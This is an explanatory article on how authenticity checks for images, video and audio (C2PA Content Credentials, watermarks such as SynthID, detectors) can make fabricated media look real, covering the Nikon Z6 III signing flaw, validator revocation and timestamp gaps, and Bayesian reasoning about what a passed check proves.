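# How Failed Authenticity Checks Make Fabricated Media Look Real

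## What does an authenticity check establish?

An authenticity check is a procedure for deciding whether an image, video or sound recording is genuine. Some checks read a record that a camera or program attached to the file. Others look for a signal hidden in the picture, and still others estimate from the picture alone whether a machine made it. People rely on such checks because looking closely is no longer a reliable way to tell. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recounts a 2022 experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which participants performed near chance at telling generated faces from real portraits and rated the generated faces as more trustworthy.

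An authenticity check can fail by passing a fake. It can also work as designed and still leave a viewer believing something false, because it didn't test what the viewer wanted to know. A hypothetical photograph illustrates the difference. It shows a flooded street, and an account on a social network posts it with the caption "Mill Street this morning, after the dam operator opened the gates."

### Provenance, authenticity and truth

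Provenance is the record of which camera or program made the file, when, and what anyone changed afterwards. Authenticity is whether the content is what the account presents it as, in this case a photograph of Mill Street taken this morning. Truth concerns the caption's claim that the dam operator's decision caused the flood.

The answers to these questions can differ. If the photograph is real but five years old, its record may be accurate to the second, but the picture is still not what the account presents it as. If somebody took it this morning but a burst water main flooded the street, its provenance and authenticity are both sound, but the caption is false. A generated picture can carry an accurate record that names the generator, which gives it excellent provenance even though it is not a photograph. A phone snapshot with no record may be authentic and have a true caption.

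Archivists drew much of this distinction long before generative AI. InterPARES's *authenticity*, a dictionary entry from a research project on digital records, defines an authentic record as one that "is what it purports to be" and is free from tampering. The entry also cites the archival scholar Heather MacNeil, who separates authenticity from reliability, the record's truth as a statement of facts. She finds that criteria for both were well established in evidence law by the end of the nineteenth century. American courts still separate the two. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that under Rule 901(a) of the federal evidence rules, a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. This standard is low, and meeting it does not prove the party's case.

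Engineers define authenticity more narrowly, and their definitions differ. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes a standard for signed provenance records. Its explainer defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify cryptographically as not having been tampered with. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, reserves "authentic media" for recordings of real scenes made by a capture device. A generated flood scene with an intact record is therefore authentic by C2PA's definition but not by Microsoft's. The five-year-old photograph meets both definitions but fails the archivists' test, which is the one the viewer cares about. The C2PA explainer also describes a badge signalling that a file and its provenance are "authentic and intact". A viewer who knows only the everyday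 meaning of "authentic" has no way to tell that the badge uses a different one. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the standard, states that C2PA supplies provenance signals but no proof of authenticity.

### Five kinds of check

Signed metadata is the most elaborate kind of authenticity check. Anyone can edit the ordinary metadata stored with a photograph, such as the date and camera model. Under the C2PA standard, the camera or program bundles its statements about the file into a manifest, together with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes when the contents do. It then signs the bundle with a secret key, and a signing certificate ties that key to a device, program or organisation. These signed records are known publicly as Content Credentials. If somebody later alters the protected material,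 the codes no longer match. Validation establishes that the statements are intact and that the signer traces back to a trust list, the list of issuers or signers that the checking software accepts. It does not establish whether the statements are true, as C2PA (2025) says explicitly in a white paper.

A watermark is a set of slight changes to pixels or sound that people do not notice but a matching decoder can detect. It may carry an identifier, or the decoder may only be able to tell that it is present. Because the watermark is part of the content, it can survive handling that strips out a manifest. Detection is probabilistic, so a decoder will sometimes miss a watermark or report one that isn't there.

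In fingerprinting, a service computes a code from the picture, without adding anything to the file, and compares it with codes in a database. The method is loose enough that a resized copy still matches. It could expose the five-year-old flood picture if somebody stored its fingerprint at the time. Because the method is loose, two different pictures can also produce the same code, and both Microsoft's study and the C2PA white paper recommend that a person review any match.

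Detectors don't rely on information added by the camera or the generator, so they are the fallback when a file carries none. A detector is usually a trained program that analyzes the content and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The number measures how closely the content resembles the real and fake examples in the detector's training data. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review from Tencent, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) hold that such a result can justify a closer look but cannot by itself establish source, authorship, permission or factual truth.

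The check most people see is a visible label, a notice on or beside a picture that someone made or changed it with AI. The label may be based on any of the other checks, or only on the uploader's declaration. Young and colleagues point out that when the label is part of the image, people can easily remove it from a fake or paste it onto something real.

### From the street to the screen

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture in Mill Street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes a manifest and signs it. She then crops the picture in a program that also supports the standard, and the program signs a second manifest that lists the crop and refers to the camera's original. The newspaper publishes the result, and a reader saves it and posts it elsewhere.

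The photograph often loses its manifest when people share it. Many platforms drop the manifest when they resize and recompress uploads, and a screenshot is a new file without one. If the newspaper also embedded a watermark or registered a fingerprint, a service can use it to look up a stored copy of the manifest. Without either, the photograph circulates with no record of its history.

A generated picture of a flood can also end up without a manifest. A commercial image service may sign a manifest that declares the use of AI and add a watermark, but a person who runs a downloadable model at home doesn't have to do either. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from such models to carry no disclosure. After a couple of reposts, a validator, the software that checks manifests, may be unable to distinguish the generated picture from the real one because neither has a manifest.

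If a manifest survives, the validator checks the signature, the certificate and whether the record matches the file. The platform then reduces the result to a badge or a line of text that fits in a feed, or quite often shows nothing. Much of the detail is lost, so the badge can look the same whether the manifest lists a harmless crop or the replacement of half the scene. Jia and colleagues want the wording to distinguish "AI-generated", "credentials unavailable" and "edited after capture", since they describe different situations.

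### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance occurs when a check passes content it should have rejected, as when a detector classifies a generated image of a flood as a photograph. A false rejection occurs when a check rejects or casts doubt on genuine content, as when a press photographer finds an AI label on her work. In research on detectors, a "positive" is usually a synthetic item, so a false acceptance appears in the papers as a false negative.

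A detector's operator has to trade the two errors against each other by choosing a threshold, the score above which the software flags an item. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 means that fewer fakes are missed but more real photographs are flagged. A single accuracy figure does not show this tradeoff, and NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the American standards agency, warns that accuracy can also be badly skewed when a test set has unequal numbers of real and synthetic items.

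### How a pass misleads

The most obvious way a check can make fabricated media look real is by mistakenly accepting it. Better technology makes this error rarer but doesn't make each case less harmful. Young and colleagues describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more the better it performs, so they are most likely to believe the fakes that the best detectors miss.

A correct pass can also mean less than the viewer thinks. If someone posts the five-year-old photograph with its credentials intact, a validator will rightly approve it because the signature is valid and nobody altered the file, even though Mill Street is dry. NIST warns of this "false sense of trust" in legitimate content that someone has taken out of context. A valid signature shows who vouched for the statements in the manifest, which tells viewers little if they know nothing about the signer. Jia and colleagues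 sketch how a careful newsroom would handle a viral video that arrives recompressed and without credentials. Reporters use detectors to find the intervals that need a closer look, trace the source, and compare any recoverable records with the claimed place and time. They may end up confident about the device that captured the scene but still undecided about the caption. Unlike a badge, the editorial record can keep those conclusions separate.

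An authenticity check can also show nothing, for several reasons. Jia and colleagues distinguish a signal that nobody ever issued from one that disappeared in circulation and one that is present but no longer valid. On most screens these would look identical. The flood picture carries no AI label, no decoder found a watermark in it, and the detector didn't flag it, so the viewer counts this as a pass.

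Missing credentials could also lead people to doubt real media. The C2PA explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that the coalition does not intend to create a two-tier system. Young and colleagues worry that people will come to doubt unsigned material anyway as signed material spreads, which would hurt, for instance, a bystander who films an atrocity on an ordinary phone. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) notes that provenance can raise confidence in what it verifies even though it cannot label everything else.

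### How much a pass should change a belief

A standard result in probability, Bayes's theorem, gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds, the chance that an item is genuine divided by the chance that it is fake:

odds of genuine after a pass = odds before × P(pass given genuine) ÷ P(pass given fake)

A hypothetical check that passes 98% of genuine items and 20% of fakes is 4.9 times as likely to pass a genuine item as a fake. If a viewer thought the flood picture equally likely to be real or fake, a pass should raise the odds that it is real to 4.9 to 1, a probability of about 83%. If the picture comes from an account whose posts are fake four times out of five, the odds start at 1 to 4 and a pass raises them to about 1.2 to 1, or 55%.

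Almost all the possible improvement in the ratio comes from lowering the second probability, the chance that a fake passes. Genuine items mostly pass the hypothetical check already, so passing all of them would raise the ratio only from 4.9 to 5. Halving the share of fakes that pass would double it to 9.8. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes this point about convincing-looking results in science, and the same arithmetic applies here.

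The starting odds that an item is synthetic matter as much when a detector flags it as when the detector passes it. Jia and colleagues consider a stream in which 1% of items are synthetic and a detector that catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of real items. Only about 48% of the items it flags are synthetic, and the rest are real items wrongly rejected. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), on the detection of AI-written text, holds a detector's false-alarm rate at 5% and varies only how common AI essays are. As they become more common, the share of its alarms that are correct rises from about 16% to 95%.

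For the same reason, a detector score of "90% AI" doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that AI made the item. That chance also depends on how common fakes are where the viewer found it, and the detector may not have that information. Forensic scientists avoid this problem by reporting the ratio itself, and *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) recommends the practice for voice recordings. A ratio of 3 means that the evidence is three times as likely under one explanation as under the other, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

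The same formula applies when a check finds nothing. Jia and colleagues write that failing to find manipulation is not evidence of authenticity. That is sound advice but slightly overstated, because finding nothing can be very weak evidence. If 99% of genuine photographs and 90% of circulating fakes carry no watermark (again, invented figures), the absence of one has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and raises the probability that a photograph is genuine from 50% to about 52%.

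This assumes that the fakes a viewer sees are typical. But a deceiver who can run the check before posting will discard the fakes that fail. With the invented check, five independent attempts give a 67% chance that at least one passes, and ten give 89%. Kamitani and Shirakawa apply the same calculation to researchers who try many analyses and report the best.

| What the deceiver posts | Ratio for a pass | Chance of genuine, from even odds | Chance of genuine, from odds of 1 to 4 |
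|---|---|---|---|
| The only attempt | 4.9 | 83% | 55% |
| A passing one of five, if any | 1.5 | 59% | 27% |
| A passing one of ten, if any | 1.1 | 52% | 22% |
| Only fakes that pass | 0.98 | 49% | 20% |

In the last row, passing the check is very slight evidence against a photograph being genuine, because 2% of genuine photographs fail while every fake on view passes. The 20% figure can still be accurate as a laboratory measurement, but it describes the fakes the laboratory was given, and viewers see only those that somebody chose to post.

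## How can fabricated content carry a valid signature?

Repeated attempts can get a fake past a detector, but they have practically no chance of producing a valid digital signature without the secret key. So when a fabricated picture has a valid signature, the cryptography has almost certainly worked and the problem is in how it was used. Someone with a working key may have signed a false statement, or got a camera to sign a picture it never took. The validator may also have skipped a check, or displayed details that the signature doesn't cover.

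### From the file to the verdict

Suppose a reader opens the press photograph of Mill Street in a validator. Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026) describes what should happen next.

The validator first has to find the manifest, which is normally inside the file. If it isn't there, the validator can follow a link to a copy stored elsewhere. Finding a manifest proves very little, since anyone can attach one to anything. The Mill Street photograph has two manifests, the camera's original and one that the editing program added after the crop. The validator compares only the most recent, called the "active" manifest, with the picture.

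The validator next checks the signature. It uses the public key in the certificate, which matches the signer's secret key, to confirm that the secret key produced this signature and that the statements have not changed since. This does not establish who owns the key, because anyone can make a key and a certificate that names a famous camera maker.

To rule that out, the validator follows a chain of signatures from the certificate to the organisation that issued it, and sometimes on to a higher authority that signed that organisation's own certificate. The chain must end at an issuer on the trust list. The validator also checks that the certificate permits this kind of signing and was within its validity period, and it tries to find out whether the issuer has revoked it. Every validator must accept C2PA's own list but may add others. According to C2PA's white paper, C2PA's list was unofficial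 until the coalition opened its conformance program, which certifies products. Any certificate issuer that meets the program's policy can now join the list.

Since version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, in January 2024, the default trust list has covered certificates for hardware and software. A photographer can still add her name to the manifest, but C2PA notes in its security considerations that the specification no longer defines how to express a person's identity. The name's reliability depends on the identity scheme she chose. When a validator reports a trusted signer for the Mill Street photograph, that signer is the editing program, and the report doesn't establish who was using it.

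Finally, the validator computes a hash of the picture and compares it with the one in the manifest. If they match, the parts of the file that the hash covers have not changed since signing. If they differ, somebody may have altered the file, or the validator may have found the wrong manifest. C2PA acknowledges that the software cannot determine which.

The reader's validator can't repeat this comparison for the camera's original, because the uncropped picture is no longer in the file. The specification requires the editing program to validate the original when the photographer imports it and to record the result. So for everything before the crop, the reader relies on the earlier check by the photographer's software.

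| Step | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Find the manifest | A record exists | Whether it is genuine and belongs to this file |
| Check the signature | The key's holder signed these statements, and nobody has changed them since | Who holds the key, and whether the statements are true |
| Follow the certificate to a trust list | An accepted issuer certified that device or program | Whether somebody else now controls the device or key |
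| Compare the hash | The covered parts of the file are unchanged | The uncovered parts, and everything that happened before signing |

C2PA has three terms for the result of checking a manifest. A manifest is "well-formed" if it follows the rules of the format, "valid" if its signature also passes, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also leads to a trust list. "Trusted" describes only where the certificate came from, but a newcomer could easily read it as a judgement about the picture.

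### A true signature on a false statement

C2PA's guiding principles say that the specification should check only whether provenance statements belong to the file, are correctly formed and are "free from tampering". The specification deliberately does not judge whether the data is good or bad, or whether the statements are true. Viewers are supposed to use the signer's identity and whatever else they know to decide whether to believe them.

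*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) calls C2PA a "declarative" system for this reason and examines files whose manifest and watermark contradict each other. It also cites joint guidance in which national cybersecurity agencies acknowledge that the standard does not stop a legitimate signer from signing something misleading.

A program can sign information that it didn't produce itself. The specification separates statements that the signer "created" from those it "gathered", but a single signature covers both. An editing program that crops the Mill Street photograph can record the crop from its own operation, but it may also sign the photographer's typed description of the scene without verifying that she named the right street.

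The Microsoft study by Young and colleagues found that records signed on a device its owner controls can contain false statements. This is hard to avoid because the owner of a camera or laptop has unlimited physical access to the machine that signs, while people who use a company's online image service have none.

### The independent analysis

The most thorough outside examination of the standard is by Golaszewski and colleagues, a group that includes academic security researchers, a forensics specialist and an employee of the US National Security Agency. Their paper, released in April 2026 and revised in June, covers version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance program. It also contains the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In a formal analysis, researchers build a precise model of a protocol and use software to work out what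 can happen when an attacker interferes, to check whether the signer and the validator will always agree on the things that matter.

According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the specification makes only two security claims. The first is claim integrity, which means validators can detect tampering with the credentials. The second is weak file integrity, which means validators can detect changes to the parts of the file that the signature covers.

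The analysis adds three goals that its authors consider essential for any provenance system:

- **Timestamp agreement:** the signing device and the validator agree on when the signing took place.
- **Validator consistency:** validators that share a specification version and trust lists give the same answer about the same file.
- **Strong file integrity:** validators detect a change to any part of the file.

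They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five, and that nobody should yet rely on it for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

That verdict is harsher than the one Golaszewski and colleagues gave in the abstract of a February 2026 talk. There they reported that in their formal models the signer and the validator strongly agree on the manifest's statements. They wrote that C2PA "achieves its limited goal" of making those statements tamper-evident, though they thought the goal insufficient. In the April version, they count even this goal as a failure, citing revocation. If a validator accepts a key that the issuer has revoked as compromised, anyone who has the key can sign anything, and every guarantee that depends on the key fails.

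The analysis gives no reason to think that a stranger can change a statement in a properly signed manifest without being detected. Whether C2PA "fails" its own goals depends on whether an optional check counts as part of the system. The check probably should count, because viewers see only the verdict and can't know which checks the software ran.

### What the camera signs

A camera signs whatever image data reaches its signing software. C2PA's security considerations give the example of an attacker who feeds the camera's processor something other than what came through the lens. The signature, certificate and hash would all pass verification, because the deception happened before the camera signed the image. Even without tampering, a photograph of a screen can carry an accurate record of its capture, which a viewer may mistake for a record of the scene on the screen.

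On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Within days, a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that a flaw let the camera sign a picture taken by a different, uncertified camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* quotes an email in which Nikon told users that it had confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. Later in September, Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

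In the same email, Nikon apologised and announced that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued between the launch and the suspension. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* gives the same account. The decision also affected early adopters who had signed real photographs with those certificates. Nikon told them that the credentials no longer counted as proof of provenance.

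The pug image still passed validation after Nikon suspended the service. The suspension stopped more cameras from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign images. Revoking the certificates works only if validators check for revocations, and Horshack found that the available tools did not do this by default. When he made one tool check for them, it correctly rejected his images. He asked the developers of a widely used validator to make the check standard. PetaPixel points out that Nikon had no control over this part of the problem.

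The problem remained in 2026. Golaszewski and colleagues ran one of Horshack's signed AI images through two validators that the conformance program had certified. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid, another company's reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

Their dates don't quite fit. They place the revocation in November 2025 and the test "over six months later", which means May 2026 at the earliest, but the summary describing the test is dated April 23. Counting from Nikon's September announcement would leave enough time, but Nikon said then that it was going to invalidate the certificates, and it may have taken some weeks to do so. In either case, a validator was still accepting the fake many months after Nikon publicly announced that it would invalidate the certificates.

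### Control of the device or the key

Nikon's flaw lay in how one camera model handled pictures. A more general attack is to gain control of the whole device and choose what it signs. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) presents an AI-generated image that verifies as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance program defines.

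In its threat model, the C2PA coalition assumes that attackers do not have signing keys, although they may try to get them. Its security considerations describe ways they might do this, such as breaking into a signing service or impersonating someone else to a certificate issuer. The coalition considers it essential to protect keys but leaves enforcement outside the specification. It also excludes attacks that depend on defeating the security of other technology, such as the computer that runs the validator.

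These limits are normal for a standards document, because a format for provenance records can't secure the devices that use it. But viewers are still exposed, because a signature from a compromised device passes the same checks as one from an uncompromised one until somebody discovers the problem, revokes the certificate and gets validators to apply the revocation. Secure hardware can make a key very hard to extract, but it will still sign whatever the device sends it.

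### When a validator skips revocation

Version 2.3 requires a validator to try to find out whether the issuer has revoked the signer's certificate, but does not always require it to ask the issuer. The validator must read any revocation information stored with the manifest. If there is none, it has to query the issuer only if it is online and "desires" to know. If the issuer offers no way to ask, the validator treats the certificate as not revoked. Skipping the online query produces an informational message, not a failure. A manifest counts as valid unless the validator finds a revocation, so a validator that skips the query reaches the same verdict as one that queries the issuer and learns that the certificate has not been revoked.

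One reason C2PA chose this design is privacy, because the issuer can learn from a query about a certificate that somebody is examining a file signed with it. Another is that signed files should remain checkable for years, including offline. The signing program can therefore request the certificate's status from the issuer when it signs a file and store the response in the manifest. With a trusted timestamp, the stored response lets a later validator establish that the certificate was good at the time. *Trust lists*, documentation from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes the standard, says that validators therefore do not need to query online services when somebody views a file.

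This works well when a thief steals a key in June and the photograph dates from March, because the issuer can revoke the certificate from June onwards and the March photograph stays valid. It works badly when the flaw was there from the start, as it was with the Nikon. Nobody had revoked the certificate when Horshack's camera signed the pug image, so an answer from the issuer at that moment would have been accurate but would not have alerted a later viewer to the flaw. The viewer would need a fresh check to find out what the issuer has learned since.

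Golaszewski and colleagues want the revocation check to be mandatory, and they reject privacy as a reason not to require it. An issuer could publish a list of all its revoked certificates for validators to download in full and search themselves, so nobody would learn which file a viewer is looking at. The specification forbids this method. C2PA objects that such lists can be large and slow to download, but that doesn't answer the point about privacy.

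It also looks doubtful that current practice protects privacy. In *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, McCollum (2026), who compared the analysis with human-rights research on C2PA during a placement at the security firm NCC Group, reports its finding that public validation websites receive the entire file, all its provenance data, the user's internet address and the exact time. For people who use these sites, skipping the revocation check protects little privacy, although the information goes to the site's operator rather than the certificate's issuer.

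### Dates that change and signatures that expire

A manifest can include a timestamp from an outside authority. The signing program sends the authority a hash, and the authority returns a signed statement of the time. The timestamp protects the signature, and the signature protects the manifest's statements. Golaszewski and colleagues found that nothing in the manifest's signed statements refers back to the timestamp, so someone can replace it without detection. When they altered an image's timestamp, validators displayed the new date with no indication that it might not be the original.

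The only thing in question about the five-year-old flood picture is its date, and a viewer who distrusts captions may well check the credentials for it. In their February abstract, the researchers instead emphasised that competing timestamps make it easy to cast doubt on a genuine photograph. To address this, they propose including evidence of the time among the statements that the signature protects.

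Timestamps also affect how long a signature remains valid. If a manifest has no timestamp that the validator accepts, the validator checks the signer's certificate against the current date, and the manifest passes only if the certificate has not expired. According to C2PA, a manifest with a trusted timestamp should remain checkable indefinitely.

Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires election records to be kept for 22 months and political advertisements for two years. These false rejections don't directly make a fake look real, but if official images routinely fail validation for clerical reasons, people may learn to ignore failed checks even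 when an image is fake.

### What the signature leaves out

Some of the file has to stay outside the hash, because the manifest contains the hash and a hash can't cover itself. The standard also lets signers leave out other parts, such as descriptive information about the photograph. A photographer may want to delete the location of a source's house, for example, without invalidating the picture's credentials. But anyone else can also change the parts the signature doesn't cover, and the signature will still be valid.

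Golaszewski and colleagues demonstrated this by altering the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, a phone whose camera is a conforming product. A conforming validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. The same change to the flood picture would leave a real photograph with a valid signature and the wrong street. On a strict reading, nothing has failed, since C2PA is meant to protect only the covered parts. But a viewer who sees a location next to a successful validation will naturally assume that the location was validated too.

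The software can warn people. The specification defines an informational message for files in which the signer excluded more than the manifest. A validator could use it to mark the location as unprotected, or could refuse to display unprotected details. Golaszewski and colleagues propose going further by protecting the entire file, with additional signatures to allow for later deletions. C2PA has instead been allowing more exclusions. Version 2.2 let signers exclude ordinary metadata, and version 2.3 extended exclusions to another method of computing the hash.

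### Validators that disagree

Golaszewski and colleagues tested several widely used validators and found images that one tool reported as valid and another as invalid. The tools could even give conflicting results about whether AI had generated the image.

The specification readily allows this. A validator has to support only one version of it. If the validator doesn't recognise an element from another version, it may ignore that element and process the rest of the manifest. Before version 2.3, a manifest had no way to declare which version it followed, and the declaration is still optional.

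Validators can also give different results because they use different trust lists. C2PA's plan for moving from its interim list to the official one kept the interim list open to new certificates until the end of 2025. Under the plan, C2PA's public validator would still show manifests that relied on the interim list as trusted, with a disclaimer about the older trust model. A validator that used only the official list could reject the same manifests.

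Software bugs can also give a signed file the wrong trust verdict. An update to the credentials software for Drupal, a system for publishing websites, fixed several such bugs, according to TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026).

When validators disagree, someone who posts a fake can link to one that accepts it, and someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can link to one that doesn't accept it. Few viewers will run a second tool, and those who do have no obvious way to decide which result is right.

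The conformance program is C2PA's answer to this problem. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) said the program helps ensure that any product with a Content Credentials badge handles the data accurately. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the version they studied set no security requirements for validators. It certified products largely on the companies' own reports, without examining how the products worked or reading their source code. The Nikon test supports their finding, since both validators that gave contradictory results had been through the program.

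### C2PA's position

Much of the criticism concerns things that C2PA never promised. C2PA leaves viewers to judge whether content is true, and it describes its security considerations as a work in progress that may have to address mistakes in the specification. Golaszewski and colleagues accept the limited scope but complain that C2PA's advocates have sometimes promised more in promotional material and public statements.

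But the security considerations also make claims that are hard to reconcile with the findings. According to C2PA, validation will detect attempts to compromise the integrity of provenance data, including "all data stored within C2PA Manifests". A timestamp that can be replaced without detection appears to contradict this. The same document lists revocation among the checks that must all succeed before content counts as valid, but the specification lets a validator skip the online query and still report the manifest as valid. The security considerations are not binding, so developers can follow the specification exactly and build a validator that falls short of the security model.

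C2PA released version 2.3 in January 2026, after the researchers began their work but before they published it. Most of the new features extend the standard to more kinds of content, such as live video and plain text, but some changes relate to the weaknesses. A manifest can now declare its specification version, and a program that checks material before adding it to a new work can record which trust list it used. C2PA also clarified how validators should handle revocation responses. Golaszewski and colleagues credit both version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of their suggestions, but they write that version 2.4, released in April, addresses none of their concerns.

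C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the analysis. Its announcement of version 2.3 mentions "stronger security" and improvements in how it validates data and detects tampering, but doesn't name the problems the changes were meant to fix.

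## What can watermarks prove, and what if the signals conflict?

As the Nikon images showed, a fake can carry a valid manifest. A watermark is a second source of evidence. The generator adds it to the picture itself, so it doesn't depend on what a later signer declares. But it carries much less information than a manifest.

### How a detector decides

*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a survey by Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), describes the usual design of a watermark. The generator starts with a short message, such as an identifier for the model. It adds redundancy so that the message can survive a few damaged bits, then uses a secret key to turn the result into a faint pattern in the picture. A detector with the same key later tries to recover the message. It scores how closely the recovered message matches the expected one and reports a watermark if the score reaches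 a threshold.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, by Nemecek and colleagues, reports a test of watermark detection on 500 generated images. The researchers added a 256-bit watermark to each image and used the share of correctly recovered bits as the score. The average score was 0.999 with the watermark and 0.502 without it, about the half expected by chance. The researchers set the threshold at 0.75, halfway between chance and perfect recovery, and the detector made no mistakes. Even after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot, no marked image scored below 0.902.

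The exact threshold hardly matters when the gap is that wide, but it does once damage has narrowed the gap. Suppose heavy editing has reduced a watermarked fake's score to 0.62. A detector with a threshold of 0.75 would miss the watermark. A threshold of 0.6 would catch it, but if the bits recovered from unmarked pictures behave like coin tosses, about 7 unmarked pictures in 10,000 would also reach 0.6 by chance, and some of those would be real photographs. At 0.75, the chance is far below one in a trillion. In the design that Cao and colleagues describe, the operator decides what rate of false detections is tolerable and sets the threshold to match.

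The best published detection figures come from Google DeepMind, which makes SynthID, the most prominent watermark for AI-generated media. In October 2025, its researchers reported results for a version meant for outside partners. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found 99.72% of watermarks under the worst of the tested alterations and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked files. The next best method found 83.37% of watermarks. Google ran these tests itself, and they don't cover the public detector, whose documentation gives no error rates and describes false positives only as very rare. Google reports about a million verification requests a day. If all of them concerned unmarked files, a 0.1% rate would produce about a thousand false positives a day.

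Whether a detector finds a watermark also depends heavily on how the picture has been altered. Jia and colleagues collect results for several watermarks at the same false-positive rate of 0.1%. A detector still found VINE-R, one of the sturdiest, in 96.5% of pictures after local edits, but in only 36.3% after someone turned the pictures into videos.

### What a found watermark shows

A detected AI watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's generator handled the file. According to OpenAI's help page, a detected signal indicates that one of its tools processed the file, but not whether the tool generated the content or edited an upload, or how much it changed. If the press photographer asks an AI tool to remove a power line from her picture of Mill Street, the result may carry the same watermark as a fabricated picture of a flood. Simons (2026) therefore goes too far in writing,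 in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, that a watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file.

For video and audio, Google's tools report which segments carry the watermark. Google gives the example of a clip with a watermark in ten seconds of the soundtrack and none in the visuals. A newsroom could learn from such a result that a real video has a synthetic voice-over, which a single label for the whole file would hide.

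The watermark may also be forged. Young and colleagues warn that an attacker can put a valid watermark on media where it doesn't belong, which could make a real photograph look synthetic. So finding a watermark leaves some doubt, though much less than not finding one.

### What a missing watermark shows

Young and colleagues cite published research that removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly with minimal loss of quality. Many deceivers won't need to remove a watermark, since an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, cited by Nemecek and colleagues, found adequate watermarking in only 38% of the AI image generators surveyed. Even among services that do add watermarks, Jia and colleagues note, one may not recognise another's keys.

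A missing watermark can still be good evidence that a picture didn't come from a generator that adds one. If SynthID's public detector matched the published figures, it would miss fewer than 3 in 1,000 watermarked pictures. But a viewer of the flood picture wants to know whether *any* generator made it. A deceiver can choose a generator that doesn't add the watermark, and then its absence is no evidence that the picture is real.

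Public tools in late 2026 vary in how carefully they handle this distinction. In early October, Google opened its SynthID Detector website, previously limited to selected testers, to anyone who signs in. It reads SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Google SynthID*, support for Apple is coming soon. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, had also adopted SynthID, but the detector's front page doesn't list it. The site doesn't check for other watermarks, such as Meta's. Google's Gemini chatbot and OpenAI each offer a separate check.

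| Tool | What it looks for | What its documentation tells users about a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | SynthID watermarks from the four companies | It does not entirely rule out AI generation or manipulation |
| Gemini app | Google's own SynthID watermarks, and Content Credentials | Google's AI did not make or edit the file, but another company's AI might have |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI's watermarks and Content Credentials | OpenAI's tools may still have processed the file, and the page can't detect other companies' output |

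Google is the plainest about its detector's limits. The detector's front page states, "This is not a general AI detector." According to the FAQ, the detector may find no watermark in a synthetic file because the file's generator doesn't use SynthID or because heavy modification has damaged the signal. The FAQ also advises users to collect more than one piece of evidence before they decide. OpenAI lists more reasons for a missed detection, including that a file predates its watermarks or that a sound clip is too short, and tells users to consider the source and context.

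Google's help page for Gemini, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, says that the absence of a SynthID watermark "means" Google's AI did not create or edit the picture. The page also says that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations, and that a very small edit may not carry one. If both are true, the absence of a detectable watermark can't prove that Google's AI wasn't used.

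According to the help page, Gemini also recognises SynthID only in the output of Google's own tools, although other companies have started to use the watermark. A picture from ChatGPT could therefore test positive on Google's detector website while Gemini reports no watermark. When Google added video checks to Gemini, it explained that the chatbot would scan for the watermark and use "its own reasoning" to compose the reply, so users don't simply get the detector's result. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) reported that Gemini had confused SynthID results within a single chat.

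A deceiver can also use the same public website to check whether a fake will come back clean before posting it. Young and colleagues had recommended that companies add safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before opening their detectors to the public, because repeated queries can help an attacker work out how a watermark functions. Google limits daily checks and bans bulk checking by software. These rules should slow systematic probing, but they won't stop someone testing a single picture.

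### When a manifest and a watermark disagree

A picture may have a valid manifest, an AI watermark, both or neither. Nemecek and colleagues use these four combinations to work out when the manifest and the watermark can contradict each other.

| | AI watermark found | No watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| Valid manifest | Consistent if the manifest declares AI, contradictory if it doesn't | The manifest is the only evidence |
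| No valid manifest | Evidence of AI, but no recorded history | No evidence from either |

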